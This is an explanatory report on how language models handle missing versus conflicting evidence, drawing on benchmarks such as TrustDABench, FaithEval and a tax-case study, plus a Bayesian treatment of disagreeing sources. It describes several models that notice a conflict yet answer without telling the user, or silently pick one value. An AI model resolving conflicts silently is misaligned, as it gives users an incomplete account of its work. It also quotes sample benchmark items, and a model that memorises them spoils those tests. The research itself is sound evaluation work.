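# How AI models handle conflicting evidence, and why it needs its own test

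## What is conflicting evidence, and how does it differ from missing evidence?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions using material supplied by a user or a search program, like contracts, spreadsheets or web pages. This material may lack information needed to answer the question (missing evidence), or two parts of it may contradict each other (conflicting evidence). Anyone who relies on a model needs to know how it behaves in both cases, because a model that handles one well may not handle the other well.

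Suppose an analyst gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet and asks for a firm's 2025 revenue, but the cell for that year is empty. A reliable assistant replies that the figure is not in the file and asks for it. It does not write zero or present an extrapolation from earlier years as the firm's revenue.

The evidence conflicts if the cell instead contains $40 million and another sheet in the same file lists $46 million for the same firm and year. A reliable assistant looks for evidence of which figure is correct, such as a note that one sheet is a draft. If it finds none, it gives both figures, names the sheet each came from, and asks which one to use.

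If the $46 million is removed and the remaining $40 million is wrong, the file contains no sign of the error. If the assistant learned the true figure in training, it should mention the mismatch. Otherwise, it can do little more than report that the sheet has $40 million.

**Missing evidence** means that an input needed to answer the question is absent, as with the empty cell. **Conflicting evidence** means that two or more inputs bear on the same question and cannot all be true as stated, as with the two sheets. **Misleading evidence** means that an input is false and nothing else in the material contradicts it, as with the lone wrong figure.

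*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests the same three situations with about 4,900 questions. In one item, a passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took transit in 2015, and the model is asked which group was larger in 2009. The right answer is "unknown". In another, two documents about the novel *Life of Pi* give the tiger different names, Richard Parker and William Shakespeare, and the right answer is "conflict". The misleading items use long invented passages. One describes magnetic wood, and the model is then asked why a branch floats. The test counts "wood is magnetic" as correct because it measures whether a model sticks to the text it was given.

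Not everyone would mark that last item the same way. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, consider a user who unknowingly supplies a wrong document. They want the model to flag the false claim, correct it, distinguish the document's statements from its own, and leave the reader able to check. The right response depends on the task, because a user who wants a summary needs to know what the passage says, while one drafting a health leaflet from it does not want its errors. There is less disagreement about how a model should handle missing or contradictory information. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses the *FaithEval* items and relates them to legal work, where an assistant should abstain when the case materials are incomplete and catch contradictions in search results.

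The distinction is older than language models. In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap considered a question-answering computer that takes its facts from several fallible sources. For each statement, the computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any has denied it. The four possible states are affirmed only, denied only, both, and neither. "Neither" means the evidence is missing, and "both" means it conflicts. A computer that can only reply "yes", "no" or "don't know" has no reply that represents conflicting evidence.

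Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, apply the idea to what a language model has learned. They ask the model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. A single true-or-false verdict would not distinguish a model that does both, and is therefore inconsistent on the point, from one that can do neither because it lacks the knowledge.

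### Source conflict and memory conflict

A language model gets its facts from two places, its training and its context. During training, it processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numerical settings, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The parameters end up storing a lot of factual information. This is the model's **learned knowledge** (papers often call it parametric knowledge), and the model can state it without reading anything. The **context** is everything the model gets to read for the current task, such as documents, tables and the results of its own searches. An answer can draw on both, and its wording may not show which one supplied a given fact.

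In a **source conflict**, items in the context contradict each other, as the two revenue sheets do. In a **memory conflict**, the context contradicts the model's learned knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and then reads a passage naming Matt Garman as chief executive from June 2024. Researchers usually call these two types inter-context and context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also describes conflict within the learned knowledge itself, which shows up when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question.

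Conflicting sources are a common problem in **retrieval-augmented generation**, where a search program fetches documents and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. The program looks for relevant passages, which may disagree with each other. Liu and Roth cite an earlier finding that Google searches returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

Memory conflict is harder to set up, because the experimenter must know what the model has learned. The usual method is to ask the model the question without any documents. *ReCon* (2026) records that unaided answer and then chooses documents that oppose it. The documents may be false, or they may correct an error in the model's memory, so a conflict alone does not show which side is right.

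A single answer given without documents is weak evidence of what a model has learned, and some researchers require more. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it across several wordings and also rejects the alternative. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents, which left 86 of 142 otherwise suitable questions.

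This checking matters for the lone wrong figure. If the firm is famous and the year is old enough, the model may have learned the true revenue, in which case the wrong cell creates a memory conflict. If the firm is small and private, the model probably has no other figure to compare with the cell, so it could not have detected the error and repeating the wrong number should not count as a failure.

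### Conflicts that evidence can settle, and conflicts that are only apparent

A **resolvable conflict** is one that the available evidence can settle. If one revenue sheet is labelled "draft, January" and the other "audited, March", the audited figure is the better-supported one. The Amazon example is also resolvable, since the passage gives a starting date and the older name can be explained as out of date. If there are no labels, dates or other grounds for preferring one figure, the conflict is irresolvable, at least until more evidence is available.

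For *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built conflicts that can't be resolved. They took questions with definite answers about spreadsheets and other data files, edited the files so that the answers were no longer unique, and checked that nothing left in the files could be used to recover the original answers. Ten experts then reviewed the results, and the researchers kept only the items for which at least 90% of the votes were "valid".

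One file was a ledger of kitchen range hoods, and the question was how many units the company had launched. The researchers added a second record for one model, with the same barcode range but a quantity of 25 where the original had 43. The true total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record is right. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column, including both records, and answered 1,176, which is wrong in either case. It should have pointed out the two records and asked which quantity was authoritative.

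**Silent resolution** means answering as if the evidence agreed, without telling the reader that it conflicts. The opposite is **surfacing**, which means telling the reader that the evidence conflicts, where it conflicts, and what depends on the conflict. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) set out an early version of this standard, in which a model should notice a conflict, pinpoint it, and offer the distinct answers the sources support.

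Shi and colleagues consider a question answerable only when the evidence is both sufficient and consistent. A deleted column makes the evidence insufficient, and an irresolvable conflict makes it inconsistent. In either case the model should abstain. **Abstention** means declining to answer, or asking for what is needed, because the evidence does not support an answer. They give full credit only when the model's stated reason for abstaining matches the actual fault, and half credit when the model notices a problem but offers a speculative answer anyway.

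Errors with missing evidence can be just as hard to notice. In another of their items, the task was to count the people who appear on both of two lists, but the researchers had removed one list. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that the file was absent and answered "0", when it should have said that the count couldn't be determined. When evidence conflicts but the conflict can be resolved, abstaining is a mistake because the evidence supports an answer.

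Many apparent contradictions are really differences in units, time period or definition. One sheet may give revenue as 40 and another as 40,000 because the first counts in millions and the second in thousands. Two figures for "2025" may cover a calendar year and a financial year that ended in June, or one may include sales tax and the other not. Shi and colleagues therefore require that conflicting values concern the same object, time, measure and business event, and they exclude ordinary repeat transactions and repeated measurements. Another part of their benchmark tests apparent contradictions by converting a column to different units and relabeling it, or by placing a column of operating profit beside one of net profit. The model must still give the original answer.

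Ordinary language also makes some compatible answers look contradictory. Liu and Roth use the example of asking what George Washington did for a living. "President" and "jazz trombonist" are both correct, because two men had that name. A model that reports a contradiction here raises a **false alarm**. Researchers also sort conflicts more finely by cause. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), for example, lists six types.

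The line between the two is not always sharp. Shi and colleagues renamed one column in a staff evaluation file so that two columns carried the heading "Total Score". The share of high performers is 58.48% by one column and 69.79% by the other. This could fairly be called an ambiguous label, because every number was correct under its original heading. But the two columns cannot both be the total score, so the file also meets the definition of a conflict. Either way, the sensible response is to ask which column is meant.

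### Confidence and grading

**Calibration** is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Conflicting evidence should lower confidence. For example, a calibrated model given two conflicting but equally credible revenue figures cannot be 95% sure of either.

Asking a question in several wordings and trusting the answers that stay the same can let many wrong answers through. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested this method on financial questions and found that 60% of all wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.80, a standard cut-off. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A model that always reads the first sheet and ignores the second would also give consistent answers.

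The other idea is using one model to grade another. Marking thousands of written answers by hand is slow, so researchers often give a second model the question, a reference answer and the response, and have it assign a label such as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". But the grader has its own learned knowledge, so a memory conflict can arise in the grader.

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 examples. Agreement was 0.90 between two humans and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the passage gave the answer as yes but recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The response followed the passage and matched the reference answer, "yes". GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its grading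 instructions did not ask it to check for that.

The choice of grader can also change which model looks better. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, a stronger grader found many more unsupported additions in the same answers, and the result of a comparison between two models depended on the grader. A small difference between models is therefore weak evidence if only one grader scored the answers.

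### The claim to examine

A test can cover missing evidence thoroughly without ever showing the model conflicting evidence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes such a test, which pairs each question with one context that contains enough information to answer it and another in which the researchers have replaced, removed or blurred the key information. A good score shows that the model can distinguish sufficient context from insufficient context. The test also includes contexts that contradict real-world knowledge, but it treats them as sufficient, and the pairs are not designed to present two rival answers at once.

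That omission matters if handling gaps and handling contradictions are different skills. If a model handles gaps well because it checks that the evidence supports its answer before giving it, the same check should catch contradictions, and a separate test would add little. But a model might do well on gaps just by noticing that something it looked up is missing. That would not help with the range hood ledger, where every cell is full and the sum runs without an error. The scores from Shi and colleagues, 16.49% on deletions and 0.46% on conflicts, give some reason to suspect that models rely on this narrower check. The claim to examine is that a model that handles gaps may still fail on contradictions, so a test of gaps does not cover both.

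## Do models do worse with conflicting evidence than with missing evidence?

"Worse" could mean that a model gets more answers wrong, that its confidence matches its accuracy less closely, or that it more often fails to notice a problem with its evidence. The experiments so far give a fairly clear answer only about noticing. While working on a task, models overlook contradictions far more often than missing evidence, at least when the gap is easy to see. Contradictory documents may also lower accuracy more than having no document at all, but that depends on which document comes first. There is no good evidence that contradictions make the mismatch between confidence and accuracy worse than gaps do.

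### Spreadsheets with missing or conflicting data

The scores of 16.49% on deletions and 0.46% on conflicts come from *TrustDABench*, released in August 2026. Shi and colleagues built it from two collections of data-analysis tasks, AIDABench-QA and DABench. One language model picked a suitable edit for each question, another made the edit, and a third checked the result. About 86% of the candidates across the whole benchmark then passed expert review.

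This left 849 questions with a deletion and 356 with a conflict. The table lists the seven kinds of edit. Its last column gives the share of all eight models' answers that contained no valid refusal, for the AIDABench-QA questions only. These shares are calculated from the failure counts that Shi and colleagues published.

| Edit | Kind | Questions | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary column, or reword the question to need a column that does not exist | Deletion | 396 | 72% |
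| Blank out necessary values | Deletion | 282 | 78% |
| Remove evidence needed only at a later step | Deletion | 121 | 79% |
| Remove one of several files | Deletion | 32 | 65% |
| Remove the sheet names or headings that show what the values refer to | Deletion | 18 | 95% |
| Add a second, different value for the same fact | Conflict | 148 | 99% |
| Give two different columns the same header | Conflict | 208 | 98% |

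Each model could write and run code to explore the files. Another language model then graded the final answer as 1 (a refusal for the right reason), 0.5 (an answer with a warning) or 0. The refusal score is the average of these grades.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall average, at 24.21%. Qwen3.7-Max scored 14.92% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.58%. The other five (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B) scored between 6% and 12.2%. So the models handled deletions badly too. For example, when the researchers deleted a "Total Score" column from a staff evaluation file, Gemini 3 Pro averaged four other scores and reported the result as the total. In about three quarters of the failures on AIDABench-QA questions, the answer contained no hint of a problem.

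Still, scores on the two kinds of fault differ greatly. No model scored above 1.54% on conflicts, so GPT-5.5's lead came almost entirely from deletions. Together, the eight models gave 2,848 answers to the conflict questions and earned about 13 points.

### Is the spreadsheet comparison fair?

More than half of the conflict questions have a duplicated header, the borderline kind of conflict, where the data can even favor one reading. In a personnel file, Shi and colleagues renamed the "Years Since Joining" column "Your Age" to match the real age column's header. Qwen3.7-Max correctly identified the age column from the values. Its mistake was failing to tell the user that it had made a choice. But dropping these questions would widen the gap, because models scored even lower when a file had two values for the same fact.

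Conflicts may also be harder to find than deleted columns. The files behind the unanswerable questions average well over 1,500 rows, and the longest has more than 261,000. A model that prints the first few rows and then adds up a column may miss two conflicting records. A deleted column is much easier to find, because the model's code fails as soon as it refers to that column.

This probably explains part of the gap, but I doubt it explains all of it. Blank cells can also be deep in a long file, and standard software skips them when it computes an average. In one file, Gemini 3 Pro averaged the transaction amounts of 20 suppliers and the transaction counts of 21, because one amount was blank. Models still gave a valid refusal more often for blanked-out values than for conflicting ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because counting blanks is a more routine step in data analysis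 than searching for conflicting records.

Models also noticed conflicts and continued without resolving them. GLM-5.2 had to fit lines to four sets of carbon dioxide readings, and the researchers had added a second, different set of readings for the final minute. The model noticed the duplicate row, checked that every value was a number and none was missing, and then ran the calculation on all 856 rows, including both versions of the final minute. In the staff evaluation file with two "Total Score" columns, GPT-5.5 counted 399 rows where the columns differed, then used the one whose name the software had left unchanged when it added a suffix to the duplicate. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

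Harsh grading can't account for the low scores on the conflict questions. A reply that gives both possible totals and explains the difference would probably earn only half credit, though it could be more useful than a refusal. But even if every point on these questions came from half credit, only about 0.9% of the answers would have earned anything.

The results have two smaller caveats. The deletions and conflicts fall on partly different questions, because not every edit suits every file. The scores also come from models that were given no specific warning. Shi and colleagues found that prompts alerting the models to possible faults raised refusal scores significantly, especially for the stronger models, although the scores stayed low.

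### Tax cases with missing or contradictory facts

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, found a similar gap in cases only a few sentences long, where the model doesn't have to find a conflict among thousands of rows. They used 91 US federal tax cases to make 78 versions that lacked a necessary number and 108 that contained an extra sentence contradicting a stated fact. The model received the relevant law and had to return the tax due, or a null value if the facts did not determine it.

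In one case, Alice earned $39,212, and she and her husband Bob filed their taxes separately. The correct tax was $6,621. When the text said only that Alice "had income", GPT-5 mini abstained. When the text said both that the couple filed jointly and that they filed separately, the model returned $6,621.

| Model | Correct on unedited cases | Abstained when a fact was missing | Abstained when facts conflicted |
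|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% |

All six models abstained less often when facts conflicted than when they were missing. The four that did well on the unedited cases each gave roughly the original answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, as if the added sentence were not there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 43.2% of the contradictory cases, but this isn't strong evidence that it noticed the conflicts, since it also abstained on 16.5% of the unedited cases.

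The main weakness is that the experiment can't separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of the kind of fact, because the missing facts were numbers, such as an income, and the contradictory facts were categories, such as marital status. A model can't begin the calculation without an income, but it can choose a filing status and continue. Sadowski and Chudziak removed numbers because a reader can often infer a missing category from the rest of the text, and they contradicted categories because two different numbers could look like an update or an approximation. The spreadsheet results partly address this weakness, because models also missed conflicts between numbers, such as the two sets of carbon dioxide readings.

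Some of the tax contradictions were also debatable. For example, a taxpayer might be described as having a child but no dependents, which is possible because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions. But this applies to at most 21 of the 108 cases, too few to explain abstention rates near zero.

A model that rarely abstains when evidence is missing can be dangerous too. Qwen3.7-Plus returned $0 for up to 47% of the cases with a missing number. A tax program could easily treat that $0 as a real result.

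### Health questions with no document, one document or two

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, May 2026) measured whether a contradiction makes a model's answers less accurate, which a refusal score doesn't show. The study gave six models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Each model answered every question under five conditions: no document, the correct document, the incorrect document, and both documents in each order.

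The models could answer only YES or NO, and their confidence was the probability they gave to the chosen word. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. The last column of the table compares average confidence with its level in the correct-document condition, derived from the shifts that Han and colleagues report between the conditions with documents.

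| What the model read | Accuracy | Calibration error | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% | 0.151 | – |
| Correct document | 91.6% | 0.057 | Baseline |
| Incorrect document | 42.5% | 0.456 | 5.4 points lower |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 4.8 points lower |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 6.0 points lower |

This is the most direct comparison between giving a model no document and giving it two that conflict, and the result depends on the order of the documents. Average accuracy was about the same as with no document when the correct document came first, but 11 points lower when the incorrect one did. If each order is equally likely, average accuracy is about 77%, roughly five points lower than with no document.

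On average, the models did worse with conflicting documents than with no document. All six did worse when the incorrect document came first. When the correct one came first, Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B still did worse than with no document, but Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better.

The five points are limited evidence because "no document" is a weak stand-in for missing evidence. The models had learned many of the answers in training, such as whether exercise can lower cholesterol. A model that was never trained on the firm's revenue can't answer from memory in this way.

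The instructions also changed between conditions. The prompt told the model to use its learned knowledge when there was no document, and to answer from the context when there were documents. A model that fully followed the second instruction and gave both documents equal weight could only guess, which would give 50% accuracy. Some of the drop may therefore come from the instruction to set aside useful knowledge. The models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and none could reply that the documents disagreed.

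The calibration results don't show that models do worse with conflicting evidence than with missing evidence, because the error with no document, 0.151, lies between the errors for the two orders. The concern for users is that average confidence stayed within a range of 6 percentage points across the four conditions with documents, while accuracy varied by 49.

The cholesterol question is an extreme case. Qwen3-8B answered YES when the correct document came first and NO when the incorrect one did, with almost 100% confidence both times. Across the six models, reversing the order of the documents changed an average of 18.6% of the answers.

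Accuracy was by far the lowest with the incorrect document alone. Adding the document that contradicted it raised accuracy by 29 to 40 points, depending on the order of the two documents. Contradictory evidence may be worse than no evidence, but it's much better than false evidence alone. A system that hid one of the two documents to avoid a conflict would risk leaving only the false one.

### Gaps that models also miss

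The spreadsheet table contains an exception to the general pattern. When the deletion removed the headings or sheet names that gave the values their meaning, 95% of the answers contained no valid refusal, close to the rate for conflicts. In one case, Shi and colleagues merged ten monthly staff lists into one sheet with no month column. The question was which store had the oldest staff in each month. GPT-5.5 found no month column and grouped people by the month in which the firm had hired them, so its table answered a different question. The 95% comes from only 16 questions, but it suggests that models also miss gaps when the remaining data still allow a calculation.

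*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied missing evidence that is even harder to notice. Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings. One distribution agreement used "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list, and another clause required the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model that reads only the reporting clause sees no sign that the word has a narrower meaning than usual. In tests where a search program supplied passages from such contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages included the relevant definition.

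The researchers also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions with and without the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 18.2% of the questions wrong without the definition and 1.8% wrong with a short explanation based on it. The error rate was 36.5% when the missing definition gave a familiar word a new meaning.

Asking again didn't reliably expose the mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong on its first attempt, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence didn't help much either. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the lower confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For familiar words with new meanings, this fell to 46%.

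Language models wrote most of these questions and their answer keys, so some keys may be wrong. Two checking models both supported the key for 18 of 20 sampled questions from the invented vocabularies. A bigger limit is that the tested models had to choose one of four options, so the study can't show whether they would have asked for a definition if allowed. But it does show that missing evidence can produce confident, repeatable errors even without contradictory evidence.

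Partial evidence also makes models less likely to abstain from answering. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that have no information about the answer with pages that give only its broad category. Among three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Granite abstained on 75.0% of the pages with no information but only 43.3% of the category-only pages. The rate fell from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2 and from 83.8% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the three models answered from category-only pages, they were right only 45.5% to 59.4% of the time.

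Some of this drop came from harder questions, since the models also guessed wrong more often on the category-only facts when they had no page. To allow for this, the researchers measured how much each kind of page raised abstention compared with no page. A silent page raised it by 28.5 points on average, and a category-only page by 14.7. After this adjustment, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page, so the effect doesn't hold for all three models. Still, a test that uses only silent pages could make a model look better at handling missing information than it is.

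### Older tests that do not settle the question

*FaithEval*, which Ming and colleagues first released in 2024, seems well suited to this comparison because it has both kinds of question. The version described in *Thomson* has 2,400 questions whose context lacks the answer and 1,500 whose documents contradict each other.

*HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of false or unsupported model output, summarizes the findings. When the answer was missing, models often gave a wrong answer with undue confidence. They also struggled with contradictory documents, especially when the contradiction was subtle. The summary doesn't rank these two weaknesses. The tests for missing and conflicting evidence also use different questions and require different answers, so either could explain a difference in scores. The models are now about two years old, so the results are more useful as history than as a guide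 to current systems.

Fact-checking systems have had similar trouble with conflicting evidence and missing evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites results from AVeriTeC, a competition in which systems search for evidence and then judge a claim. In the competition's second round, no system scored above 0.1 on either claims with too little evidence or claims with conflicting evidence. Scores this close to zero can't show which problem is harder.

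### Models that check the evidence first

The results on noticing look different when the model's job is to inspect the evidence. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) built a three-stage system with GLM-5.2 in August 2026. One stage made a decision about a consumer-finance complaint, an audit stage looked for problems, and an escalation stage tried to deal with them. Rahman ran 60 cases through it in four versions: clean, compressed with details lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting information.

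The success rate was between 42% and 52% on clean evidence, depending on the stage, and zero at every stage in the other three versions. Because it was zero for both omission and conflict, the results can't show which does more harm. The zeros are also partly a product of the scoring. An output succeeded only if it had the required format and the model gave a positive judgment of validity, so a model that correctly reported a serious contradiction could count as a failure.

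The audit results are more informative. Among outputs in the required format, the audit stage flagged all 52 cases with conflicting evidence and all 41 with missing evidence. It also judged all 30 clean cases valid, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. But the escalation stage recovered none of the 37 conflicting-evidence cases and none of the 32 missing-evidence cases that it answered in the required format. This is less surprising given that settling a contradiction often takes new evidence. Rahman did not test whether a further search or a human reviewer would have helped.

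Sadowski and Chudziak also asked their models to check whether the facts in the tax cases were complete and consistent, without calculating anything. The four models that did well on the unedited cases flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions, although they had abstained on at most 15% of the same cases when asked to solve them. So the low scores on contradictions don't mean that the models can't recognize them.

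When checking, the models labeled 95% to 100% of the cases with a missing number as incomplete, which looks better than their record on contradictions. But they also labeled 80% of the unedited cases incomplete, and only 2.5% contradictory. Some of those "incomplete" labels were reasonable, since the original cases leave out details such as age or itemized deductions. Even so, a warning about a contradiction was much stronger evidence of a deliberately added fault than a warning about a missing fact. Users will soon learn to ignore warnings about missing facts if they appear in almost every case, even if they cover nearly all the real gaps.

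Models, including newer ones, sometimes answer even after noticing a problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 all answered one impossible problem with numbers that solve the stated mechanics only if the reader ignores a given gauge reading. These are individual failures, so they don't show how often newer models do this. The two experiments that found a large gap between missing and conflicting evidence used older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the most recent, and the gap may have narrowed since then.

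## What does disagreement between sources tell a careful judge that silence does not?

Disagreement between sources can leave a judge as unsure of the answer as silence does. But it is also evidence about how far to trust the sources, and it sometimes rules out most of the possible answers. Probability theory quantifies these effects, so it can show what a model loses when it ignores a disagreement or treats it as silence. People also react to disagreement, though not always in line with the theory.

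### When opposed reports cancel out

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a shipment reached the warehouse on Monday. Going by past deliveries, the chance is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such a figure when evidence comes in:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The warehouse clerk, who is right about deliveries 90% of the time, says the shipment arrived. The clerk would say this with probability 0.9 if it had arrived and 0.1 if it had not, so the ratio is 9. This raises the shopkeeper's odds from even to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Then the driver, who is just as accurate and hasn't spoken to the clerk, says it did not arrive. That report has a ratio of 1/9, so the shopkeeper's probability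 returns to 50%, the same as if neither had said anything.

*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives a formula for the probability that a claim is true, given any number of reports from independent, equally reliable sources. If the sources are as good at recognizing true claims as false ones, only the difference between the number of reports for and against the claim affects the result. Five reports against five leave the probability at 50%, and three against one give the same probability as two against none. A judge who keeps only the final probability therefore can't tell whether ten sources split evenly or none reported.

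Opposed reports don't always cancel out, because some sources make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose the clerk and the driver each confirm 90% of the deliveries that happened, but also 30% of those that didn't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by 3 and a "no" divides them by 7, so if the odds start even, one of each leaves a 30% probability that the delivery happened. Haenni and Hartmann describe an extreme case, the tests that computers use to find large prime numbers. A prime always passes, while other numbers sometimes pass by luck. A single failure therefore proves that the number isn't prime, however many times it has passed.

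Silence can also be evidence. If the driver texts after 80% of deliveries and never otherwise, the lack of a text lowers the probability of a delivery from 50% to about 17%. Silence leaves the shopkeeper's estimate unchanged only when it is equally likely whether or not the delivery happened.

The cancelling also depends on there being only two possible answers. Suppose that in the file with two revenue sheets, the true figure could be any of ten, each with a 10% chance before the sheets are read. Each sheet is right 90% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other nine figures. If one sheet gives $40 million and the other $46 million, those two figures now have a chance of almost 48% each, and the other eight share less than 5%. An assistant that answers "the revenue is unknown" is treating this file like an empty one, although the sheets have narrowed ten possible figures to two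 likely ones.

Disagreement is also useful as a warning. Two independent witnesses who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. On the other 18% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. A shopkeeper who always sides with the clerk will be right 90% of the time, with or without the driver's report. But the report shows which cases justify a phone call to the warehouse, and resolving the disagreement silently discards that information.

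### What the judge learns about the sources

So far the shopkeeper has known how accurate the witnesses are. Suppose instead that each is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or a guesser, right 50% of the time. Both may be good sources, both may be guessers, or there may be one of each, and disagreement is more likely in some of these cases than in others.

Two good sources disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If at least one source is guessing, they disagree half the time, because a guess is as likely to match the other report as not. The new probability of each case is its starting probability times the chance of disagreement in that case, divided by the sum of these products across all cases.

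| The two witnesses | Chance at the start | Chance that they disagree | Product | Chance after they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 25% | 18% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| One good, one guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 59.5% |
| Both guessing | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 29.8% |
| Total | 100% | – | 42% | 100% |

The chance that both witnesses are good falls from 25% to about 11%. The chance that the clerk is good falls from 50% to about 40%, which is 10.7% plus half of the 59.5% chance that exactly one witness is good. The same goes for the driver. The shopkeeper still thinks it 50% likely that the shipment arrived, but now has less reason to believe either witness about anything else. The clerk's next report has a 66% chance of being right, down from the 70% it would still have if neither witness had said anything.

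That drop is modest, and another report can reverse it. If a third witness of the same unknown quality agrees with the clerk that the shipment arrived, the clerk's chance of being good returns to exactly 50% and the driver's falls to 31%.

A source loses more credibility when it contradicts itself than when another source contradicts it. If the clerk gives opposite answers to the same question on separate occasions, and any mistakes are independent, the chance that the clerk is good drops from 50% to 26%, because one of the answers must be the clerk's mistake. The two revenue sheets are in the same file, so if one finance team produced both, they are closer to this case than to a disagreement between separate sources.

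How much a disagreement matters depends on how often good sources disagree. If even a good source is right only 60% of the time, as might be true of long-range forecasts, two good sources disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as two guessers. A disagreement then lowers the chance that both are good only from 25% to 24%. Disagreement between two economists about growth five years from now is therefore weak evidence against either, but if two accountants disagree about last year's cash balance, something has probably gone wrong.

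The shopkeeper's prior opinion also affects how much to trust each source. Suppose the shopkeeper was already 90% sure that the shipment had arrived. The two reports still cancel, so that figure stays at 90%, but the disagreement no longer counts equally against the clerk and the driver. The clerk's chance of being good rises to 60%, and the driver's falls to 21%.

This is reasonable if the 90% was well founded. If it wasn't, the shopkeeper may have lowered their trust in an accurate driver who was right. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two models that revise belief in a claim and trust in its source together. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source is never wrong and an unreliable one answers at random, so a single disagreement proves that at least one witness is unreliable. The other, by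 the philosopher Erik Olsson, also allows for a source so often wrong that the judge should believe the opposite of what it reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic problem of using uncertain beliefs to work out whom to trust.

A judge could avoid the circle by assuming a fixed accuracy for every unknown source. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) gives 66% as an example, on the grounds that people wouldn't bother to communicate unless they were right more often than wrong. But then even blatant disagreement couldn't change the judge's opinion of a source.

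People seem to revise their trust in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) told participants what a fictional person had claimed. One claim was that drinking plenty of fluids is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and a less expected version recommended Valium. Unexpected claims lowered participants' trust in the person making them.

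The order of the reports should not affect any of these results. Merdes and colleagues point out that a judge who weighs all the reports together reaches the same answer in any order, but a judge who revises trust after each report, and then starts again from the revised figures, may not. They find it hard to see this dependence on order as rational. By this standard, the health answers that changed when Han and colleagues swapped two documents were mistakes, because the order had nothing to do with which document was right.

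### When one report copies another

All of this assumes that the witnesses reached their conclusions separately. If two independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, both say that the shipment arrived, the odds that it did are 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If one is only repeating the other, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for a single report.

The judge often doesn't know whether a report is a copy, but even a small suspicion matters. A 10% chance that the second report is a copy cuts the odds from 81 to 1 to about 43 to 1. At a 90% chance, the odds are just under 10 to 1, so the second report adds almost nothing.

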